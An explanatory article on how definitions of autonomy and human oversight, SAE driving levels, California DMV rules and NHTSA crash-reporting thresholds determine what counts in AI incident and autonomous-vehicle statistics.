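# How definitions of autonomy determine what counts in AI incident and deployment statistics

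## How a count of autonomous systems is made

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that selects and carries out at least some actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless taxis, certain weapons, some software that sorts loan or benefit applications, and AI agents, which are AI systems that take several steps toward a goal, usually through software tools, without step-by-step instructions. Governments, companies and researchers publish figures about all of these. Some count crashes. Others count AI incidents, which are events where an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm (a few sources also include near misses). Still others estimate how much of an agent's work no person checked.

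Each of those figures depends on an earlier decision about which systems are autonomous and which merely assist a person, and there is no common definition to guide that decision. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the lack of an agreed definition of "agent" as the first difficulty in studying agents. Two offices can therefore review the same accident records and publish quite different counts of accidents involving autonomous systems without either making a mistake.

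### Designed, configured and observed autonomy

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the traffic ahead slows. Its makers built it to brake and accelerate without driver input, and this designed autonomy is the same in every car of the model. Its configured autonomy is what the settings allow in a given deployment, so it changes when a driver switches the system on for the motorway and off in town. Its observed autonomy is what the system did alone in a particular event. If a lorry cuts in and the car slows, the system may have braked by itself or the driver may have braked first, and nobody can tell which from the brochure or the settings.

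Writers on AI agents often treat autonomy as a property of an agent's design. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a decision for developers. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts their five levels and adds that a low level is often deliberate in high-stakes work, because checkpoints and reviews satisfy accountability rules.

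*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) comes closer to measuring how an agent is configured. It describes a way of rating agents by reading their code, and applies it to AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. The rating depends partly on whether the agent runs directly on the user's machine or inside a container, a walled-off software environment that stops it from directly altering its surroundings. Because the method doesn't include monitoring after deployment, it can establish what an agent has permission to do but not what it has done in use.

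Anthropic measured how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Newer users turned it on fully in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%, although both groups had the same options. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so a session without approvals could still involve a person. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together, rather than a fixed property of a system. This describes observed autonomy well, but it is less help to an official who has to classify a product from its design alone, before anyone has used it.

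Capability is different from autonomy, though people often measure it instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, separates how independently an agent acts from how well it scores on benchmarks, and finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks. One scale it reproduces puts systems that can do a single automated task at the lowest level. An email spam filter would be at that level, even though nobody approves its decisions.

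Observed autonomy is the hardest of the three to establish. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, points out that existing scales apply at the design or testing stage, while a system in the field may act more or less independently than its stated level suggests. The scales also require knowledge of the system's goals and mission, which an onlooker usually lacks. Pittman suggests comparing a machine's visible actions with a table of what a human would do. This method is still only a proposal, and it would establish only a minimum level of autonomy.

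Numbered levels of automation go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles that set out a ten-level scale. The best-known levels today are those for cars.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the person's role. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither. A system is supervised if someone has the job of approving its actions, or of watching and stopping them, so the supervisor may be in the loop or on it.

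DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which described only two kinds of control system, those with a human in the loop and those without. A middle category came later, and by 2012 Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a report on the dangers of autonomous weapons, used all three: robots that fire only on a human command, robots that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them, and robots that need no human input.

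DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop describing people as in, on or out of the loop. He argues that a driver using cruise control is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, including steering and the choice to switch the system on, but the same driver, doing the same things, is on the loop if it covers only the management of speed and distance. The problem gets worse when a person gives an order and the machine works out the rest. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards someone who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, while DiNapoli finds it tempting to place that person on the loop.

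He also objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum quality of involvement, so it covers a clerk who clicks "approve" several hundred times an hour. That may well be reason enough to find another standard for governing weapons. The terms are still usable for counting, as long as whoever compiles the figures states which task the loop encloses and accepts that "in the loop" describes a person's place in the process, not how attentive they were.

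### Four choices behind every count

Anyone who compiles a statistic on autonomous systems makes four choices, whether or not they write them down. The inclusion rule determines which systems or events are counted. The reporting threshold is how severe an event must be before somebody has to report it. The counting unit is what one entry stands for, such as a crash, a report, a product or a company. The fourth choice is who reports, which limits the statistic to what that party can see and is willing or obliged to pass on.

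An inclusion rule can easily let in too many systems. The OECD wrote in 2019 that AI systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and the EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same words. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) observes that this makes autonomy a spectrum. The wording suits a law meant to apply widely, but as a test for autonomous systems it would exclude almost nothing, since even a system with very little autonomy has some level of it. The result would be close to a count of all AI systems.

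A rule such as "no human took the decision" produces the opposite error. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. Under the strict rule, none of those cases would count. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), rejects the assumption that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS would have the organisation treat the system as if it operated autonomously, though it does not class every recommendation tool as an automated decision-maker. A count on that basis would include the Durham cases, even those in which an officer read the file carefully and agreed with the rating.

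A definition can also leave out systems in less obvious ways. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the "user" whose involvement lowers an agent's autonomy can be another AI agent, so an agent overseen only by another program could be counted as supervised.

A count can depend on how a single word is read. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The word "can" suggests that the test is what a weapon is designed to do, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reads the test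 as "able and authorized", which makes the weapon's configuration relevant too. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. It is therefore an autonomous weapon under the first reading and a semi-autonomous one under the second.

The reporting threshold is applied after the inclusion rule. If a regulator collects only crashes with injuries, the figures omit crashes that only dent a bumper, so raising the threshold lowers the count even if no car drives better. The effect can differ between driverless cars and human drivers. If driverless cars have many scrapes and few serious crashes, a high threshold will make them look better compared with human drivers, and a low one will make them look worse.

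The choice of counting unit can greatly affect the results, as it did in Anthropic's study. The company could not reliably link separate requests into sessions for customers who build their own agents on its models, so it counted tool calls, the single actions an agent takes through software. An agent that edits a file 200 times therefore counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single email. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, but Anthropic warns that deployments with many steps are over-represented, so software engineering's share of the agents themselves may be much smaller than half.

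The same study covers only one company's models, and it leaves out rare uses because it drops groups of similar actions that too few customers perform. It found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. An AI model judged this from the context of each call. Manual checks showed that the model sometimes found a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But the company also notes that customers may review an agent's work later, where it cannot see them, so the figure could also miss some human involvement. The 73% is therefore better read as a rough estimate of visible involvement than as an upper limit on involvement of every kind.

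### An invented example

In this invented example, 100 harmful events all involved systems built to be able to act alone. In 40 events, a person approved each step. In 35, a person watched and could have stepped in, and in 15, no person was present. For the other 10, nobody recorded whether a person was present or what they were doing.

| Inclusion rule | Events that clearly qualify | Events that might qualify | Autonomous events |
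|---|---|---|---|
| No person watching | 15 | 10 | 15 to 25 |
| No approval of each step | 35 + 15 = 50 | 10 | 50 to 60 |
| System able to act alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The low end of each range assumes that all ten unrecorded events fail the test, and the high end assumes that all ten pass. The third rule has no range because it concerns designed autonomy, which an investigator can look up without knowing what anyone did during the event. The other two rules depend on observed autonomy, so gaps in the records make their counts uncertain.

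A compiler who prefers single figures to ranges may drop the ten events and work from the remaining 90, which gives 17% autonomous under the first rule and 56% under the second. These figures hold only if the dropped events resemble the recorded ones, which is doubtful when a form may be blank because no one was there to fill it in. In a real case of this kind, a 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

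The rules can also produce different trends. Suppose the next year brings the same 100 events, except that in ten of them people now watch instead of approving each step. The first rule still gives 15 to 25 and the third still gives 100, but the second now gives 60 to 70, so a newspaper could truthfully report a rise in autonomous accidents. Anthropic's users made the same shift from approving to watching as they gained experience.

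Which of the three rules is best depends on what the count is for. A city deciding whether driverless vehicles need attendants would want the first, because it isolates the events where nobody was present. An office that approves products before sale would find the third more useful.

### Lines drawn for other purposes

Most of the definitions in use were written for purposes other than counting. The Department of Defense says its directive on autonomous weapons is meant to set policy and assign responsibilities. The directive also imposes a requirement on weapons that meet its definition. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, explained that any part of the department that wanted to develop an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an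 exemption. Cyber weapons were exempt, so a count of autonomous weapons based on these reviews would have included no cyber weapons, however many the department had.

Statistics tend to inherit legal definitions of autonomy because compilers rely on reports required by law, and only systems that meet the legal definition have to be reported. Drafters worried about harm may write a broad definition so that someone is accountable for each system, while those worried about paperwork may write a narrow one. Neither group has much reason to consider whether the resulting category would be a good denominator for incident rates.

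A legal threshold for autonomy also gives people a reason to keep their systems on one side of it. If the duties apply only to systems that act without a human, the easiest way to avoid them is to add a human. DiNapoli, borrowing from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, calls this the urge to "slap a human in". Adding one lowers the number of autonomous systems, even though the machines do as much as before.

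Governments can also change what counts as autonomous. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, the number of autonomous weapons in its inventory could rise as soon as the updated directive was signed, even if it had fielded no new weapons.

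## Design intent: levels of driving automation and who assigns them

Many regulators take their rule for which road vehicles to count from one document, J3016. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued the document's levels of driving automation in 2014. California's current rules cite the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. SAE calls the levels technical rather than legal and leaves their use voluntary, but a state gives them legal force when it writes them into its rules.

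### The driving task and the six levels

J3016 starts from the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of it, so a passenger who types in an address has taken no part in the driving task. For cars, SAE has therefore already settled the question that troubled DiNapoli, of how much activity the loop includes.

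The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The "fallback" is the response when the system fails or the car leaves that domain. Either a person resumes driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a stable stop. SAE gives the example of a driverless car in a city centre that develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help.

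The levels depend on who does which part of this work:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Person on call | Limited |
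| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Even a Level 5 system may stop for a flood or a white-out, because it only has to drive where a typically skilled human reasonably could.

The scale covers only systems that do part of the driving continuously. It excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. A car that brakes by itself for a child is therefore at Level 0 if the driver is otherwise doing all the driving, even though no person decided to brake.

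A level also belongs to a feature, not to a whole car. One car may have a Level 4 parking feature and a Level 2 motorway feature, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. A statistic on "Level 4 cars" could therefore include all cars that have a Level 4 feature or only those that were using one, and the second number may be much smaller.

### Who must watch the road

On a motorway, a Level 2 car and a Level 3 car can look identical from outside, because both stay in lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. A Level 2 system detects only some hazards, so the driver has to watch the road throughout and deal with whatever it misses. A Level 3 system monitors the road itself. The person in the driver's seat may look away but has to take over when the car signals them to, or when something has obviously broken, and the system must keep driving for at least several seconds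 after the signal. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over.

A Level 2 driver is therefore on the loop, while a Level 3 user is out of the loop until the car issues a takeover request. This is why the boundary between driver assistance and automated driving systems (ADS) falls between Levels 2 and 3, even though the technology may be similar.

The level depends on the role that the design gives the person, whether or not the person performs it. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. By the same reasoning, a Level 2 car is still Level 2 when the person behind the wheel is asleep. The observed autonomy of that trip is very high, but a crash would go into the statistics as a Level 2 crash.

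In a letter to SAE, Auto Innovators (2022), the American carmakers' association, complained of "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over what drivers must do at Level 2. S&P Global Mobility, an analyst firm, finds J3016 vague about the transition from Level 2 to Level 3 and reports that the industry has adopted "L2+" as a goal in its own right. The chair of the J3016 committee rejected such labels in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), saying "There are no in-betweens!" Counts that follow the standard therefore classify cars advertised as Level 2+ as Level 2.

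SAE International tried to use plainer wording in the September 2026 revision of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which includes the need for continual supervision in the short description of Level 2. The taxonomy still assigns roles according to the system's design rather than what anyone actually did.

### Why the manufacturer decides

Under J3016, the manufacturer determines a feature's level, operating domain and proper use. SAE provides a flow chart for assigning levels but notes that the answers "cannot be empirically derived". For example, a track test can show that a car stops for a fire engine, but not whether the manufacturer expects the driver to be watching in case it doesn't.

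The maker's instructions to the user are part of that expectation, so a company can more easily lower a system's level than raise it. To reach Level 3, it has to build a system that monitors the whole driving scene, cannot be used outside its domain and alerts the driver in time to take over. But it can keep a very capable system at Level 2 by telling drivers to supervise it, because SAE's criteria set minimum capabilities for each level and no maximum. Where Level 3 brings permits and reports that Level 2 does not, companies can therefore largely choose whether they are counted.

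There are good reasons to assign levels by design intent. Drivers need to know before setting off whether they must watch the road, and a level fixed by design stays the same on every trip. If the level depended on performance, a software update or heavy rain might change it, and a court would have to determine afterwards who had been responsible. A rule based on observed behaviour would be worse, because a Level 2 driver who fell asleep could argue that the car had been driving itself and that they no longer had to watch the road. Regulators also need to know who requires a permit before the cars reach the road, when there is no driving behaviour to observe.

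The weak point is that a company may describe its intentions differently to different audiences.

### How regulators have classified Tesla

In October 2020 Tesla released software called Autosteer on City Streets, which it also calls Full Self-Driving (FSD). In a letter to the company, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2021) described it as allowing a car to drive to a destination the driver chose. According to Tesla, it responded to stop signs and traffic signals and made turns at junctions. Based on these descriptions alone, it could pass for an automated driving system (ADS).

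Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its "Full Self-Driving" software did not make cars autonomous. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reported on a November 2020 letter in which the company listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and road debris. In a second letter that December, quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla said it did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the entire driving task. Even the final release would therefore remain at Level 2.

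Meanwhile, the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, was predicting Level 5 by the end of 2021. California DMV officials asked Tesla about this in a call on 9 March, according to the department's notes (California DMV, 2021). CJ Moore, one of Tesla's representatives, replied that Musk's tweet did not match engineering reality and that the company was at Level 2. According to the notes, Tesla would need to reach one or two million miles per driver interaction to move to a higher level. This implies that a system earns its level by driving well, whereas in J3016 the level is a division of work that the maker chooses. A system could meet Tesla's target and still be at Level 2 if drivers had to supervise it.

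At the time of the call, 824 vehicles in 37 states, most of them in California, were running the software on a trial basis and had covered more than 153,000 miles. Tesla recorded failures and each time the feature was switched off. Moore called these events "disengagements", California's term for the events that companies testing autonomous vehicles had to report. Tesla did not have to report its disengagements because the state's testing rules did not cover Level 2 systems. In a letter that April, the DMV recorded Tesla's description of the feature and its promise to seek permits before operating anything at Level 3 or higher.

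The DMV had evidence beyond Tesla's word. techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* quotes the department's director, Steve Gordon, on a demonstration in November 2020 in which the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". After consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley, the department agreed that the system was at Level 2. However, the demonstration was weaker evidence for Level 2 than it seems, because an unfinished Level 4 system would also be unable to do the whole task.

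NHTSA reached the same classification in a 2024 investigation memo, which called FSD a "partial automation system", J3016's name for Level 2. FSD was still Level 2 in August 2026, and drivers remained responsible whenever they used it, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, while American customers still buy Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

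Tesla's ride service is harder to classify. When it opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the passenger seat, and Tesla reported crashes there to NHTSA as ADS crashes. A few weeks later the company began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with a driver supervising from behind the wheel, so these were Level 2 trips in an ordinary chauffeured car. In California, both the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission regulate robotaxi companies. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the DMV's latest rules do not change the commission's requirements.

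This is all consistent with J3016, under which the level belongs to the feature in use, but it makes "the number of autonomous Teslas" hard to define. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reported that customers' cars will drive unsupervised only as part of the company's small robotaxi fleet. If that happens, the number could become even harder to define, because the same car could take its owner to work at Level 2 and then carry passengers for the rest of the day with an ADS driving.

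### California's definition and its disengagement reports

California's rules long excluded cars with driver-assistance systems that needed a person's "constant control or active monitoring". California DMV's *Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2025) shows that wording alongside the draft replacement. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one that has an automated driving system (ADS) and can operate within its domain without a person controlling it or monitoring its driving. The definition also refers to vehicles "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5. A test vehicle still counts as autonomous if someone inside is monitoring it, so a company cannot take a prototype out of the programme by adding a safety driver.

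The larger change is in what evidence the department can consider. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed letting it use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle's features reach Level 3, and the final rules list manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other regulators, and media sources as examples. The DMV could now weigh a chief executive's public promises against what the company says in its letters. The rules do not specify how much weight such promises should carry, or whether a goal for a future product is evidence about the software already in customers' cars. The DMV can now overrule a manufacturer's label, but the manufacturer will usually still know the most about the design.

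For years, California's most quoted figures on autonomous driving came from disengagement reports. Under section 227.50 of the earlier rules, the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text*, companies testing autonomous vehicles had to report each time the system failed and switched off, or the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Each such deactivation counted as one disengagement, and the company judged whether safety had required it. A company with cautious drivers could therefore easily report more disengagements than one with worse software and bolder drivers.

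Several groups of vehicles never appeared in these figures:

- Level 2 cars, including every customer's Tesla, because they were not autonomous vehicles under the rules.
- Driverless taxis in commercial service, because the duty applied to testing. The most mature systems thus left the count as they succeeded.
- Heavy trucks, which California did not allow to drive autonomously on its roads until the 2026 rules.

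The new rules abolish disengagement reports. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and describes the old rules as requiring companies to report any deactivation, even a precautionary or routine one. That description is broader than the wording of section 227.50, and the difference suggests how loosely people had come to read the figures. Companies will instead report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably.

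The new rule should remove a lot of noise, but the new figures can't be compared with the old ones. Suppose test drivers take over 100 times in a year, 80 times out of caution and 20 times because a sensor or computer has failed. If the company had been reporting all 100, its count now falls to 20 even though the cars drive exactly as before. It is also unclear whether a bad decision counts as a malfunction when the equipment works, such as when the car misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver intervenes. The company will make that judgment first, as it did under the old rule.

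California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other new data that companies must supply, including hard braking, miles travelled and, for vehicles operating without a driver, "immobilizations", where the vehicle gets stuck. Mileage measures exposure, and without it a rise in failures may mean only that there are more cars. Some of these provisions took effect immediately, and others will be phased in. None of them apply to Level 2 cars unless the DMV decides that a system's assigned level is wrong.

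### Koopman and Widen's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, used SAE's design-intent principle to challenge Tesla's label in a 2021 commentary for the legal news site JURIST. They questioned whether Tesla's beta releases broke the rules on testing autonomous vehicles on public roads. J3016 classifies a prototype by what the finished product is meant to do, so a system intended to be Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. If Tesla intended FSD to drive without supervision one day, customers using the beta were testing an ADS, regardless of how Tesla described it in letters to the DMV.

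If California had accepted this in 2021, the pilot cars driving there would have needed testing permits. The state's figures would have included their miles and reportable disengagements, with ordinary customers as the test drivers.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise ISO 26262, a leading safety standard for vehicle electronics, for implicitly assuming that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. They point to one driving automation system whose cars kept hitting stopped vehicles and crossing lorries. The manufacturer said that the design relied on drivers to avoid such collisions, yet "crashes keep accumulating nonetheless". If drivers regularly fail to do what the design requires of them, a classification based on that requirement does not reflect how the cars are driven. Judged by the level alone, every one of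 those crashes would look like a lapse of supervision. The paper does not propose replacing SAE's levels, but its argument is a reason to record what drivers did alongside the level.

One reply is that critics expect too much of a vocabulary. The J3016 committee's chair told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering that the standard "is a convention" that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent, and the 2026 edition states that it is not a safety standard. Koopman's *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) also warns readers not to confuse what the standard says with what might be best for safety. This is a fair defence of SAE, but it is less useful to a state that uses the levels to decide who needs a permit, because the label then has consequences whether or not SAE intended them.

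Tesla also replied in its letters that it never intended the city-streets feature to take over the whole driving task. Six years later, its customers still have to supervise, which supports Tesla's account of the product it was selling. Its plan to let some of the same cars drive unsupervised in 2027 supports the critics' account of where that product was heading. The disagreement depends largely on whether software that changes with every update is one feature with a long-term goal, as Koopman and Widen's argument requires, or a series of features with modest goals, as Tesla's requires.

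### The British alternative

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the transport secretary the final decision on whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it intending a feature to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The safety principles that guide authorisation must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company has to accept responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives.

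The British test draws the line in much the same place as SAE does between Levels 2 and 3, since both depend on whether a person has to watch the road. But in Britain an official checks the claim before it counts. Ministers said in 2025 that they aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, so it has not yet produced a run of statistics. Once it does, the number of self-driving vehicles should be unusually easy to establish, because it will be the number the government has authorised.

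The maker's intention is still the first half of the test, so a vehicle that was never meant to travel unmonitored fails, however capable it is. The Act therefore guards mainly against companies that claim too much, while California's power to question a company's own classification also guards against those that claim too little. If a carmaker sells a very capable system in Britain and tells its customers to keep watching the road, its vehicles will not be counted as self-driving, and those customers will remain legally responsible as drivers. In California, the DMV could now examine the same system and decide that it is autonomous.

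## Engagement at the time of a crash: the US federal statistics

An SAE level describes how a maker intended a feature to work, but the feature may have been off when the car crashed. US federal crash statistics therefore add a second test, engagement, which is roughly whether the system was on during or shortly before the crash. The figures come from a Standing General Order, a legal demand for crash reports that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, first issued in June 2021. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reported that 108 companies received the order, including carmakers, AI firms and ride services. NHTSA has since amended it three times, and the latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025.

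NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects. A report may lead it to inspect a crash site, demand more data or seek a recall. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the scheme, calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of technologies. Journalists and researchers make those comparisons anyway because they have little other data. The order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation, according to IIHS (2026), a road safety institute funded by American insurers.

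### When a system counts as engaged

A crash can enter the statistics if a Level 2 system or an ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. NHTSA uses this window because a system may hand back control just before an impact. If NHTSA looked only at the moment of collision, a car whose system disengaged one second before it hit a wall would appear to have been driven by a human.

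The 30-second window also takes in crashes caused by human mistakes. At 65 mph a car covers more than half a mile in that time, so a driver can switch the system off, drive by hand and hit someone through inattention, and the crash still counts as a driver-assistance crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, asked NHTSA to cut the window to five seconds, the period in UN Regulation 171, which European regulators use. NHTSA refused, arguing that drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether they or the car is driving, and that a new window would make it hard to compare trends with earlier years. It invited more research on the question.

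Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a system also counts as engaged if someone tried to hand control to it within the window, even if the system rejected the attempt. If a driver presses the button, doesn't notice the refusal and leaves the road ten seconds later, the crash is therefore counted as one with the system engaged, although the system's observed autonomy was nil. This rule is sensible for finding defects, since a car that lets people believe it is steering when it isn't may well have one, but it means that a system recorded as engaged was not necessarily driving.

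The level of the system still depends on its design. NHTSA defines an ADS as a Level 3, 4 or 5 system that can perform the whole driving task, "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", and it includes any prototype whose finished version is meant to be an ADS. A test car therefore counts as an ADS car even if an employee sits at the wheel and watches the road throughout. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating Avride's ADS after 16 crashes in Texas. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in every crash, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

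A person watching the road from the driver's seat of a Tesla running FSD has much the same job as Avride's monitors. But FSD is a Level 2 system, so its crashes go into the Level 2 figures.

NHTSA categorizes a crash by the highest-level system engaged at any point in the 30-second window, as defined in its guide to the data files, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). If an ADS hands over to the driver, who turns on a Level 2 feature and crashes 20 seconds later, the crash counts as an ADS crash. IIHS has asked NHTSA to also record the exact level in use immediately before impact, which would show when a human was driving and separate Level 3 from Level 4.

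### Which crashes companies must report

The reporting thresholds are much lower for an ADS than for a Level 2 system. Companies must report the more serious crashes within five calendar days of learning of them, and the others by the 15th of the following month.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system engaged | ADS engaged |
|---|---|---|
| A death | Five days | Five days |
| Someone taken to hospital for treatment | Five days | Five days |
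| An air bag deploys in any vehicle involved | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| None of the above, but a vehicle needs towing | No report | Five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and the ADS vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly |
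| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, in any other case | No report | No report |

Vulnerable road users include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It does not matter which vehicle struck them or whose air bag deployed. A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and two vehicles behind it collide.

The same crash can add an entry to the federal figures if an ADS was on but not if a Level 2 system was on. Suppose a car drifts out of its lane at 15 mph and scrapes a parked van. The damage comes to $600, nobody is hurt and the air bags do not deploy. If a Level 2 system was on, nobody has to report the crash. If an ADS was on, the company must include it in that month's reports because its vehicle struck another. If the damage is bad enough that the car has to be towed, the ADS report is due in five days, but the Level 2 crash is still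 not reportable.

If instead the van hits the car while the car is waiting at a red light, neither version is reportable at $600. NHTSA designed the exceptions to filter out many cases where another driver runs into a stationary ADS vehicle. It accepts that automation can contribute to such a crash, perhaps because the car stopped somewhere no human would have. It still receives reports of the serious crashes, and it considers reports of minor ones less likely to contain information it can act on.

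The $1,000 threshold can also capture minor damage. The Alliance points out that a small scrape on a modern car, especially one covered in ADS sensors, can easily cost more than that to repair. Two equally minor collisions may fall on different sides of the threshold because one car has a more expensive bumper.

The tow-away rule applies to vehicles "equipped with an ADS", whereas the property-damage rule applies only if the ADS was engaged. On a literal reading, if a car with both a Level 3 and a Level 2 feature has a tow-away crash with only the Level 2 feature on, its maker must report it, but the maker of an ordinary Level 2 car would not have to report the same crash.

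### The latest counts

NHTSA publishes three data files and updates them monthly: one for ADS crashes, one for Level 2 crashes, and one for crashes where the company did not report which type of system was engaged. In NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), filed with the May notice, the agency used its records to estimate how many reports it would receive in a year:

| Reports expected in a year | Level 2 | ADS |
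|---|---|---|
| First reports due in five days | 3,704 | 2,810 |
| First reports due monthly | None | 2,615 |
| All first reports | 3,704 | 5,425 |
| Later updates | 333 | 112 |

Companies reported almost 50% more ADS crashes than Level 2 crashes. But the 2,615 monthly ADS reports all concern property damage that no Level 2 company would have to report. Excluding them leaves 2,810 ADS crashes, and the Level 2 thresholds would exclude more, because some of the remaining reports concern only tow-aways. If the Level 2 thresholds applied to both, Level 2 systems would have at least 894 more reportable crashes a year than ADS. Neither comparison accounts for exposure, and far more cars have Level 2 systems.

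NHTSA also gives a grand total of 9,574 "responses", which includes 445 updates that do not represent new crashes.

The Level 2 estimate is the better supported of the two. NHTSA first described it as a high-end figure but later found it consistent with the reports it had received under the new rules. It also fits outside evidence. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, Tesla reported 135 Level 2 crashes for March 2026, 207 for May, 209 for June and a record 236 for July. At July's rate, Tesla would report 2,832 crashes in a year. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculated from NHTSA's files that Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all Level 2 reports, so the whole industry would file about 3,300.

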